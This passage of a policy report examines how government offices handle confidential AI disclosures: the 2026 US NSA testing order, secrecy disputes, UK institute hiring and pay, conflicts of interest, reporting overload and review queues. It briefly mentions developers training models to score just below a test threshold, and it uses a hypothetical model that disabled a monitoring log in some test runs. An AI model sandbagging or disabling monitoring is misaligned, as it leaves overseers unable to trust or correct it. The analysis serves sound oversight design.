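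The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies that use it early to strengthen their defences. These partners get the model before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If partners have the model for two weeks before the public launch, the government could have it for more than six. Access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing.

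Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the benchmarking is not part of the voluntary framework. The NSA can presumably test a public model without its developer's help, but nothing in the order requires a company to hand over an unreleased one. Companies may still feel they have little choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order.

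The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders know its intake rules only from press reports. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework limits which government employees can use a model, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed logs of who has access. Several offices share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix it.

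A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reports that the White House showed companies the final text at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have largely had to rely on memory. Its sources still did not know how to contact the government or who would review the models. If these reports are right, the framework has careful rules for storage and logging but by then had not given developers a named recipient.

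The order also created a barrier between agencies by giving no role to CAISI, which had tested models under two administrations. It does require consultation with the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it, while the White House was working on the order. The separation could lead to mistakes at both CAISI and the NSA. CAISI's testers know how earlier models behaved but may not know the classified threshold, and the NSA analysts who do know it may lack CAISI's results for comparison.

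Collecting confidential material in a few places also creates risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises developers to weigh the effects on their intellectual property and competitive position before taking part.

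The rules on sharing with allies are also unsettled. The 2024 agreements anticipated work with the British institute, but in October 2026 Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside could say whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

### The dispute over secrecy

The order does not require the framework itself to be classified. When the White House declined to release it in August, an official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the text (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

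On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Of these, 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld the messages partly under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, because it had drawn the names from companies' customer lists. That is a plausible use of the exemption. The government did not claim Exemption 4 for the seven-page framework, and relied on national security, a cybersecurity statute and the privilege for internal deliberations. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so this claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless someone classified the text later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling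 on the refusal.

The case for classifying the cyber tests is stronger. They may contain working attacks on real software, and a full list of the tests would show adversaries which weaknesses worry the government. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold. Detailed results would also help spies choose which model to steal.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export controls offer a precedent, since for decades the government published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption products, and kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses a key length in advance but can measure a model's hacking ability only after training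 it. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, combined with tests for dangerous abilities, while conceding that developers can structure their training to stay under a computing limit. Even an imperfect screen would improve on the arrangement one of Axios' sources described, in which the government assumes that companies will know when they are building a new frontier model.

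The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The order clearly lets the director set the standard but is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it. If the federation reads the order correctly, a badly designed test could clear a dangerous model, and the people who designed the test would also be checking its result.

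As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal would lengthen a review that may last only 30 days. The named centres also work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of developers. Still, the plan would provide a second technical opinion while keeping the tests secret, so secrecy is a weak argument against it.

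The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access by August, with no published eligibility rules. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access and deny it to the other. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to challenge, and they need not reveal anything about a model's capabilities.

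### Choices for an intake office

An office can make most of its intake decisions before it receives anything. If it has chosen badly, signs usually appear well before a serious leak or a missed danger.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Which uses of the material the agreement permits | Staff find a danger and need the developer's consent before they can warn anyone |
| Whether to test remotely or take a copy of the model | The developer's next model does suspiciously well on the same test questions, or the office cannot account for every copy |
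| Who receives the material | Developers ask whom to contact, or two offices hold different versions of one report |
| Who may read it | Most readers are senior officials, and none has run a comparable test |
| How much to classify | Testers cannot explain a flaw to the engineer who has to fix it |
| Which other bodies may see it | An agency responsible for the threatened systems learns of the finding from the press |
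| What to keep and what to delete | A new model arrives and nobody can compare it with the last one, or old model weights are still on a server |
| What to tell the public | The office will not disclose even how many models it has reviewed |

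## Hiring and keeping people who can understand the material

Access rules only help if some permitted readers can understand the material. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that a model's results on hacking tests depend on how much computing the testers let it use, so low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An official who does not know this may find a low score reassuring, while a specialist would ask how much the developer spent on each attempt and whether a criminal group could afford more.

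Each kind of disclosure needs a different mix of skills.

| Disclosure | Skills | A question a specialist would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | Machine learning, software engineering | Have we found the setup in which the model performs best? |
| Capability test results | Evaluation design, knowledge of the subject tested | Did the model fail the task, or was the task faulty? |
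| Assessment of biological misuse | Biology, with laboratory experience | Would these instructions work in a real laboratory? |
| Security and safeguard details | Cybersecurity | Which route to the model's weights did the developer leave untested? |
| Assessment of internal use | Machine learning, ideally experience inside a developer | Which changes to the training code did no human review? |
| Incident report | Investigation, law | Do the logs support the developer's account, and when did the legal deadline start? |

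Testing AI models takes judgement that a table of scores doesn't show. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so testers have to try many setups. They must then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it just tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was flawed.

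A contract manager can confirm that a developer's report arrived on time and covers the agreed topics, and can hire a consultant to read it, but cannot easily tell whether the consultant is careful. Generalist officials are still essential for advising ministers and running the office, and training helps them. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK institute, said a course he developed there with a colleague had reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Such a course can prepare officials to understand a briefing, but probably not to find errors in a developer's experiment.

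### Whether expertise changes outcomes

Research on longer-established regulators suggests that capable staff improve results, though it rarely isolates the effect of technical knowledge. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors in the United States, where a rule has them take turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, and bank failure rates were higher where state supervisors were more lenient. Differences in resources explained part of the gap. State supervisors also gave more weight to local economic conditions, and better training might not change that.

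*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied US federal purchasing offices and found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. Because competent offices may receive easier contracts, the study used changes in competence caused by the deaths of certain employees, which were unrelated to the contracts. Cooperation within the office appeared to be a key driver, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that one brilliant specialist is not enough.

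Both studies compared thousands of routine decisions. An AI institute examines only a few dozen models, and nobody can count the disasters it prevents, so a comparable estimate for AI is unlikely soon.

### The UK institute's staff and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute has gone further than most government bodies in competing for these specialists. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year. Its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200 staff, with more than 100 in technical roles. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the institute's August 2025 total at around 250, with about 90 in technical roles. If the institute counted staff the same way both times, it lost a fifth of its workforce while adding technical staff. It may instead have stopped counting some contractors or secondees (people on loan from other employers).

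The Institute for Progress's plan for a larger US centre assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, which it describes as in line with the UK institute. The advert implies a ratio nearer one to one, although the non-technical half includes policy and national security staff. An office that budgeted only for testers and a few support staff might produce excellent findings but have nobody free to take them to ministers.

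The AI Security Institute pays above normal civil service scales by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary base salary. In an April 2026 advert, a Level 4 researcher has a base salary of £42,495 and an allowance of £42,505 to £52,505, so the allowance is at least half the pay. Total pay at Level 7 is £145,000, according to a copy of another advert on JobLeads. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary, so at Level 7 it is worth about 14% of total pay.

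The table compares these salaries with others. The first figure comes from a June 2026 advert by The Alan Turing Institute, a publicly funded research body. The Level 3 figure comes from Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advert, and the director general's comes from Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| AI security post at the Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,465 |
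| UK institute, technical Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| UK institute, technical Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK institute, technical Level 7 | £145,000 |
| UK institute, director | £100,000–£162,500 |
| Director general responsible for the institute | £174,000 |
| Top of the main US federal pay scale, Washington, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Technical staff at leading AI developers | Often $1 million or more, according to Transformer |

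The institute's best-paid engineers can therefore earn more than a director at the bottom of the pay range, which is unusual in government. They still earn roughly a fifth of a $1 million package, and Transformer reports that some packages reach hundreds of millions. The American pay ceiling is almost the same as the British one at May 2026 exchange rates. The Institute for Progress argues that the US centre must use special pay authorities to exceed it for senior researchers. The EU AI Office has advertised lower salaries, between $55,000 and $120,000, although its staff pay little tax.

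### Faster hiring and open nationality rules

Higher pay would achieve less if candidates had to wait months for an offer. British law normally requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition, but leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which enforces the recruitment rules, can allow exceptions. From 2024 it let the institute pilot "Class Approvals", which allow a department to make several appointments without seeking permission for each. The approvals limit the types of role and require technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reports its appointments, and the commission publishes the senior ones.

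Wallich argues that some ordinary hiring safeguards, such as hiding candidates' names or asking everyone the same questions, make niche talent harder to spot. A researcher's published work may be the best evidence of skill, and it is hard to assess without knowing who wrote it. Freedom to skip these safeguards does make favouritism easier, so the commission's monitoring is important.

The institute may struggle to keep staff hired through Class Approvals. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at the institute, including research engineers, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 are temporary and last 24 months. The head of testing, whose appointment the institute reported in April 2025, will therefore reach the end of that period around spring 2027. Two years is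 long enough to learn how one developer's models have changed over several releases, and the institute could lose that knowledge just as it becomes useful.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting narrows the choice further, because the middle level usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest usually requires ten. *Research Scientist*, an advert on IT Jobs Watch for a chemical and biological research job, specifies the highest level and states that this largely restricts the job to UK nationals. The institute's open nationality policy therefore helps least in hiring people to work on some of the most dangerous material.

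### What keeps people in government

Governments mainly offer work that is hard to find elsewhere. The institute advertises early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and the chance to publish. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, a former team leader at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave another reason for joining as chief scientist: he thought coordination on AI was important and short of resources. Many employees turned down multimillion-dollar offers for what some called a government "tour of duty", according to a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

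Early access to new models is part of what the institute offers recruits, so a dispute over that access can also make hiring harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House's request that companies withhold new models from the institute lasted 17 days. A short interruption probably drives few people away, but a lasting one would remove a major reason to accept lower pay.

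Secondments reduce the sacrifice of working in government, since a specialist can return to a university or non-profit afterwards. They are riskier when the home employer is an AI developer, because the specialist would be reading the secrets of their current employer's rivals.

Most of the visible turnover is among leaders. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By 30 November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). By then the careers page listed Irving as a former chief scientist. At the end of September, Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet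 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Government kept some of this experience. Leung became the institute's vice-chair, and Ilott now leads the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's department, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). But these moves are a poor guide to turnover among engineers. The careers page listed no open technical roles in November, which could mean that few engineers were leaving or that the institute had stopped replacing them.

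### Conflicts of interest

Former employees of AI developers are valuable hires partly because governments know little about how companies build their models. The New York Times reported that the UK institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train leading models, although the institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Someone who has written a developer's internal risk report knows what such reports tend to leave out. But that person may also have conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the company, having friends there or hoping to return.

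Studies of other agencies have reached different conclusions about how much the prospect of a private job affects officials. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission across 284 civil cases from 1990 to 2007. Overall, the results were consistent with ambitious lawyers enforcing the law more aggressively to show off their skill, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

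This may be because courtroom victories are public, while a lenient patent decision attracts little attention. Confidential AI testing seems closer to patent examination, because the developer can see which tester pressed hardest but other employers usually cannot. An office can reduce the danger by having a second specialist with no ties to the company review every important finding.

Divestment, or selling shares in the companies an official oversees, removes the most direct financial conflict. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, so a $100,000 stake could have grown to more than $20 million, before accounting for newly issued shares. A strict divestment rule will deter long-serving employees of successful developers, who often know the most. American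 law lets federal officials defer capital gains tax when ethics rules require a sale, but does not compensate them for the growth they give up.

Recusal, which keeps officials out of cases involving a former employer, deters fewer recruits but excludes some of the people best able to understand that employer's reports. If two of six cyber specialists came from OpenAI, the team would lose a third of its capacity whenever an OpenAI report arrived. A narrower rule could let them explain the company's tools and vocabulary to colleagues but bar them from writing the conclusions. This would still give a biased official some influence, so the office should record what they contributed.

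Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving government. Under the UK's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants*, these restrictions last one year for middle and junior grades and two years for most senior civil servants. Many leavers do not need to apply for approval, because the rules require it only in certain circumstances. For a researcher on a 24-month contract, a full one-year ban on joining a developer would mean three years away from the industry's pay and newest methods.

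British officials are still arguing over how strict the Business Appointment Rules should be. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, said the earlier system was too slow and "puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an ethics watchdog called for stronger rules and for the government to explore sanctions for breaking them. The Civil Service Commission published its own review of the rules for senior officials in November.

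A government could pay specialists during the waiting period, but a paid year after every two years of work would raise the salary bill by half. Or it could limit the ban to companies whose material they had recently read. That would work for a tester who had handled one developer's models, but an experienced tester may have read confidential files from every leading developer and so be barred from all of them. A permanent duty of confidentiality and a temporary ban on dealing with the former office would deter such a person from government work less than a ban on working in the industry would. But neither rule would stop testers from going easy on a future employer while still in government, so the office would still need the second reviewer.

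## Sorting more information than officials can read

A specialist who needs a week to work through one developer's risk report can manage fewer than 50 a year, even with no test results, incident reports or new model versions to read. A developer can therefore disclose everything the law requires and still leave officials uninformed if nobody reads the important passage. Research on American environmental rules and on bank reporting has found that companies often have reasons to send too much information even when they have nothing to hide.

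### How the law rewards excess

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The agency must consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit their length, number or quality. A company that dislikes the proposal can send technical studies, letters and follow-up memos, and then petition the agency to reconsider the finished rule. The company does not have to convince anyone, because its opponents give up if the file becomes too expensive to follow.

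Wagner calls this "information capture". It can happen to officials who are determined to resist the industry, whereas older theories of capture depend on officials who sympathise with the industry or tire of resisting it. The company that benefits may not intend the capture. A company that leaves an argument out of the record may be unable to raise it in court later, but it faces no penalty for including a hundred weak ones. Environmental groups with small budgets stop reading, and the agency loses critics who would have identified the important points free of charge.

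Wagner blames this on "filter failure" rather than open government. The term refers to the law's failure to make participants sort and condense their material before they submit it. Wagner's proposed reforms include filters on participants, advocates appointed to represent missing interests, and a chance for agency experts to draft policy before lobbying and litigation start.

The argument applies only partly to confidential AI disclosures. A voluntary testing institute has no duty to answer every page, and courts do not review its findings. The argument applies more to the EU AI Office, because a provider can challenge a fine in court, which gives lawyers on both sides reason to enlarge the file. Secrecy also worsens one of the problems Wagner describes, because outside critics never see a confidential risk report, while an environmental group can at least start reading the public record.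 An office could partly replace these critics by appointing a cleared specialist to argue against the developer's conclusions.

### The "crying wolf" model

Penalties can also lead to too many reports. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. Regulators fine banks for failing to report suspicious transactions, but not for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models mathematically how banks behave under those rules.

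The model assumes that the bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal, and that a short report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. Nobody can verify afterwards what the bank knew. Events then follow in five steps:

1. A transaction is either money laundering or legal.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it a high or low warning signal that is usually right.
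3. If it has monitored the transaction, the bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees only whether a report exists, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves money laundering and the bank filed no report, it fines the bank.

Reports lose their value when a bank reports too many transactions. To use invented figures, suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are criminal and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the criminal transactions and for 90 of the 900 legal ones. If it reports only those 180, half of its reports point to a crime. If it reports all 1,000, only a tenth do, and the government learns no more than it could have assumed without the bank.

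The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose monitoring a transaction costs the bank $20, filing a report costs $100, and the government discovers the truth about 2% of unreported transactions. A transaction with a low signal has a 1.2% chance of being criminal, so the expected cost of not reporting it is roughly 0.024% of the fine. If the fine exceeds about $410,000, that cost is higher than the cost of filing, and the bank reports everything. If the fine is below about $21,000, the bank does better not to monitor at all. The bank monitors every transaction and reports just the suspicious ones only if the fine is between those amounts.

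Raising the fine therefore increases successful prosecutions up to a point, after which they fall back to the level the government would achieve with no reports. The public is then worse off than with no fine, because it also bears the cost of monitoring and filing. Takáts proposes lower fines, a fee for each report, and a "safe harbour" period in which banks that report well face no fines. The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more and the bank is already more likely to be caught.

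AI laws create some of the same incentives. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for an incomplete answer, but it has no separate penalty for burying a complete one in thousands of irrelevant pages. But two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers less well, because a developer can explain at length how worried it is, and officials can ask the few leading companies follow-up questions. Logs and internal messages also often show later what the developer knew. A regulator can therefore require developers to rank their findings by seriousness, and punish them for rankings that are inconsistent with their own records.

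### What happened to the banks' reports

American data from the period Takáts studied fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, worried that banks were filing to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. Still, prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons, particularly after the attacks of September 2001. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out reports that helped to convict someone of a more serious crime.

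In Italy, however, anti-money-laundering inspections led banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, especially when the authority took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* by comparing banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. The finding is consistent with the model, in which pressure improves reporting until the pressure becomes excessive, but it suggests that regulators should find out how good the reports are before they reduce penalties.

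American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether the reports were useful, so nobody knows exactly what share investigators use. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 banks that filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. The banks that kept records said that a median of 4% led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The real share may be higher, because the institute represents banks, which would like fewer duties, and because a bank cannot tell when an investigator reads a report without contacting it.

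The figures are very different when counted by investigation. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the criminal cases that the US tax authority opened in 2025 had at least one bank filing linked to the main subject, although some of these filings were routine reports of large cash transactions. Among active FBI investigations, the share linked to such filings ranged from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for organised drug crime.

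Suspicious activity reports can play a part in most investigations even if the majority are never useful. The five FBI programmes for which FinCEN gives figures had about 20,000 reports on their subjects in 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies used more, but only 11.7% of the tax authority's new cases began with a bank filing. Investigators usually already had a suspect and searched the database for the name. The reports work well as an archive, but few of them prompt an investigation.

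An AI office can build a similar archive of developers' earlier reports and explanations. But officials need to be alerted to a warning about an unreleased model before its release, when they have the best chance to prevent harm.

### The Madoff complaints

Officials can also miss a warning when they have very little to read. Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, ran a multi-billion-dollar fraud, inventing trades and paying old clients with new clients' money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantive complaints about his fund between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, according to the official findings reproduced in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations without finding the fraud.

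The agency initially mishandled the warnings. Its examinations office had no formal procedure for tips and complaints and waited unreasonably long to act on credible ones, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). A heavy workload may have contributed to the delays, but the inspector general blamed a lack of procedures and insufficient review of the complaints.

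The later failures came mainly from a lack of expertise. One team consisted entirely of lawyers, whose experience was mostly in general litigation rather than share and options trading, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. Many members accepted Madoff's explanation that he timed the market by "gut feel". An outside regulator who answered the investigators' basic questions about options told them they were not ready to question Madoff, but they did so two days later.

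The staff also failed to follow up on evidence they had requested. An assistant director asked a financial institution for records of trades that Madoff said he had cleared through it, and learned that his account showed no activity in that period. The official assumed that a foreign broker had handled the trades, and the examiners did not recall seeing the reply. Madoff later gave investigators his account number at the central depository for US shares and expected them to discover the fraud within days, but they never checked the account.

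The SEC team that examined Madoff's firm already had the important documents, so a filter for volume would have done little to help. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended assessing tips within 30 days, starting examinations within 60, training examiners better, and requiring them to verify a sample of transactions with an independent party. With the deadlines alone, the same lawyers would only have arrived at Madoff's office sooner. An AI office likewise needs to know whether its staff missed a warning because they never read it or because they did not understand it. More readers or a better search tool helps only if they never read it.

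### How a queue outgrows its deadline

An office with enough expertise can still finish its reviews too late. Suppose one team handles all disclosures, a review takes 5 working days on average, and disclosures arrive at random. The average time from arrival to completion is then 5/(1 − u) working days, where u is the share of the team's capacity in use.

The delay grows quickly because random arrivals come in clusters, and the team cannot carry unused time from quiet days into busy ones. The table uses these invented figures and a deadline of 30 calendar days, which is usually about 21 working days.

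| Share of capacity in use | Average time to completion | Reviews that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 working days | 5% |
| 50% | 10 working days | 12% |
| 80% | 25 working days | 43% |
| 95% | 100 working days | 81% |

With 250 working days a year, the team could complete at most 50 reviews. At 40 disclosures a year it uses 80% of its capacity, and at 47 or 48 it uses 95%. Seven or eight more disclosures a year therefore make the average wait four times as long.

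The 30-day deadline matches the maximum access period in the White House order of June 2026. A team at 80% of capacity would finish 43% of its reviews late. The rest would be on time even though the average is 25 working days, because a few very long waits pull that average up. To complete 95% of its reviews on time, the team would have to be free about 70% of the time, which a budget official might well regard as waste.

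The formula assumes that disclosures arrive independently, the team takes them in order, review times vary widely, and the workload stays steady long enough for the averages to settle. If every review took exactly 5 days, the average would be 15 working days at 80% of capacity and about 53 at 95%. Several teams sharing one queue would also shorten the wait, and one busy month would not produce a 100-day wait. But developers watch each other's releases and may submit models at the same time, which makes queues longer.

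Officials work differently when they fall behind. A team with ten days left to review three models will probably skip some tests on each. The office may then meet every deadline while its reviews get worse, so it should track the hours spent on each review as well as the completion date.

Putting urgent disclosures first greatly speeds up their handling. If they use 20% of the team's capacity and the team interrupts other work for them, they take about 6 working days on average, however busy the team is otherwise. If the team is 80% busy overall, everything else takes about 31 working days. A review of a dangerous model could therefore easily miss the deadline if someone wrongly marks it as routine, so the first sorting needs an experienced specialist.

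### The 2026 backlog of AI-found software flaws

Software maintainers faced this problem on a much larger scale in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and security researchers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. It lists many of these findings in a public ledger.

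*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports how a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck sorted the 7,349 entries in the ledger as of 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger lists only a fifth of what the model had found. Anthropic's dashboard counted 37,966 "candidates", which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes and suspected flaws, counted before anyone assesses them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was "bottlenecked" on human capacity to validate the findings.

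Repairs were even slower. Between 8 September and 2 November the total grew by 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same period. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover and fix the flaw first.

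The figure of 217 probably understates the project's usefulness. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Large companies with paid engineers seem to have coped better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

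Anthropic then moved some of the sorting to the maintainers. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked to receive everything, and launched a scanner that lets maintainers request and sort findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity, according to Poireault.

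That result seems to conflict with the outside firms' 94.2% confirmation rate. But the firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and if they began with the most promising ones, the rest would contain a higher share of false alarms. The result also comes from only one project, curl. Anyone who receives AI-generated findings should therefore ask how the developer chose the sample behind an accuracy figure.

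A government office could soon be in the maintainers' position. A developer can use its models to test a new system around the clock and write up every odd result, while the office has the same few specialists to judge them. Something similar may happen in banking, where an expert interviewed by Thomson Reuters predicted that AI agents would produce more suspicious activity reports, though not necessarily better ones. An office can protect itself by stating in its agreements how many findings it can assess each month and asking for the most serious first. Anthropic's disclosure policy has a similar principle of pacing reports to what maintainers can handle.

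### Ways to sort the material

The hypothetical case of the disabled logging tool, with its 3 strange runs out of 200, is a useful test for any sorting method.

A standard template would put every developer's answers in the same order, so that officials could quickly find the section on oversight failures and compare it with last year's. Officials would learn of the logging incident if the template covered every test in which a model interfered with monitoring, whatever the suspected cause, but not if it covered only "confirmed loss-of-control incidents." Templates also tend to accumulate unnecessary questions. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that banks struggled with fields on the cash-transaction form that some law enforcement agencies rarely used. The office should delete questions whose answers it never uses and add an open one about what surprised the developer most.

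Severity thresholds cut the volume much further. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit unchanged since 1972. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of those reports through FinCEN's portal. GAO calculated that adjusting the limit for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut each year's filings by at least 90%. Thresholds work less well when filing depends on judgement. Doubling the dollar limits would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to FinCEN figures cited by GAO.

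Thresholds also encourage evasion. A developer could describe one serious failure as several minor faults, much as money launderers split large deposits into amounts just under $10,000. The logging incident would fall below most thresholds because it hurt nobody and had an innocent explanation. An office can reduce this risk by requiring full reports for serious incidents and one-line log entries for minor ones. Three entries in six months about disabled monitoring would then justify a closer look.

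A summary signed by a senior executive gives that person a reason to find out what the report contains. The executive may still believe the engineers' explanation of the logging fault and leave the fault out. If the law punishes only omissions, the company's lawyers will lengthen the summary until it lists everything, as the bank in Takáts's model reports every transaction. A two-page limit would work somewhat like a reporting fee, since each item the company adds leaves less room for another. The law should also not punish a developer for leaving out a minor risk if it ranked its findings honestly.

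Random deep review can find problems that the developer did not recognise or did not want to emphasise. The office chooses some reports, or some test runs within a report, at random and reads everything about them. If its analysts read 20 of the 200 transcripts in the example, they have a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three strange runs. Reading 100 raises the chance to 88%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a rare failure in one model unless the sample is large. It works better as a deterrent, because a developer that misleads officials in every report will probably be caught eventually, provided it does not know in advance which parts the office will choose.

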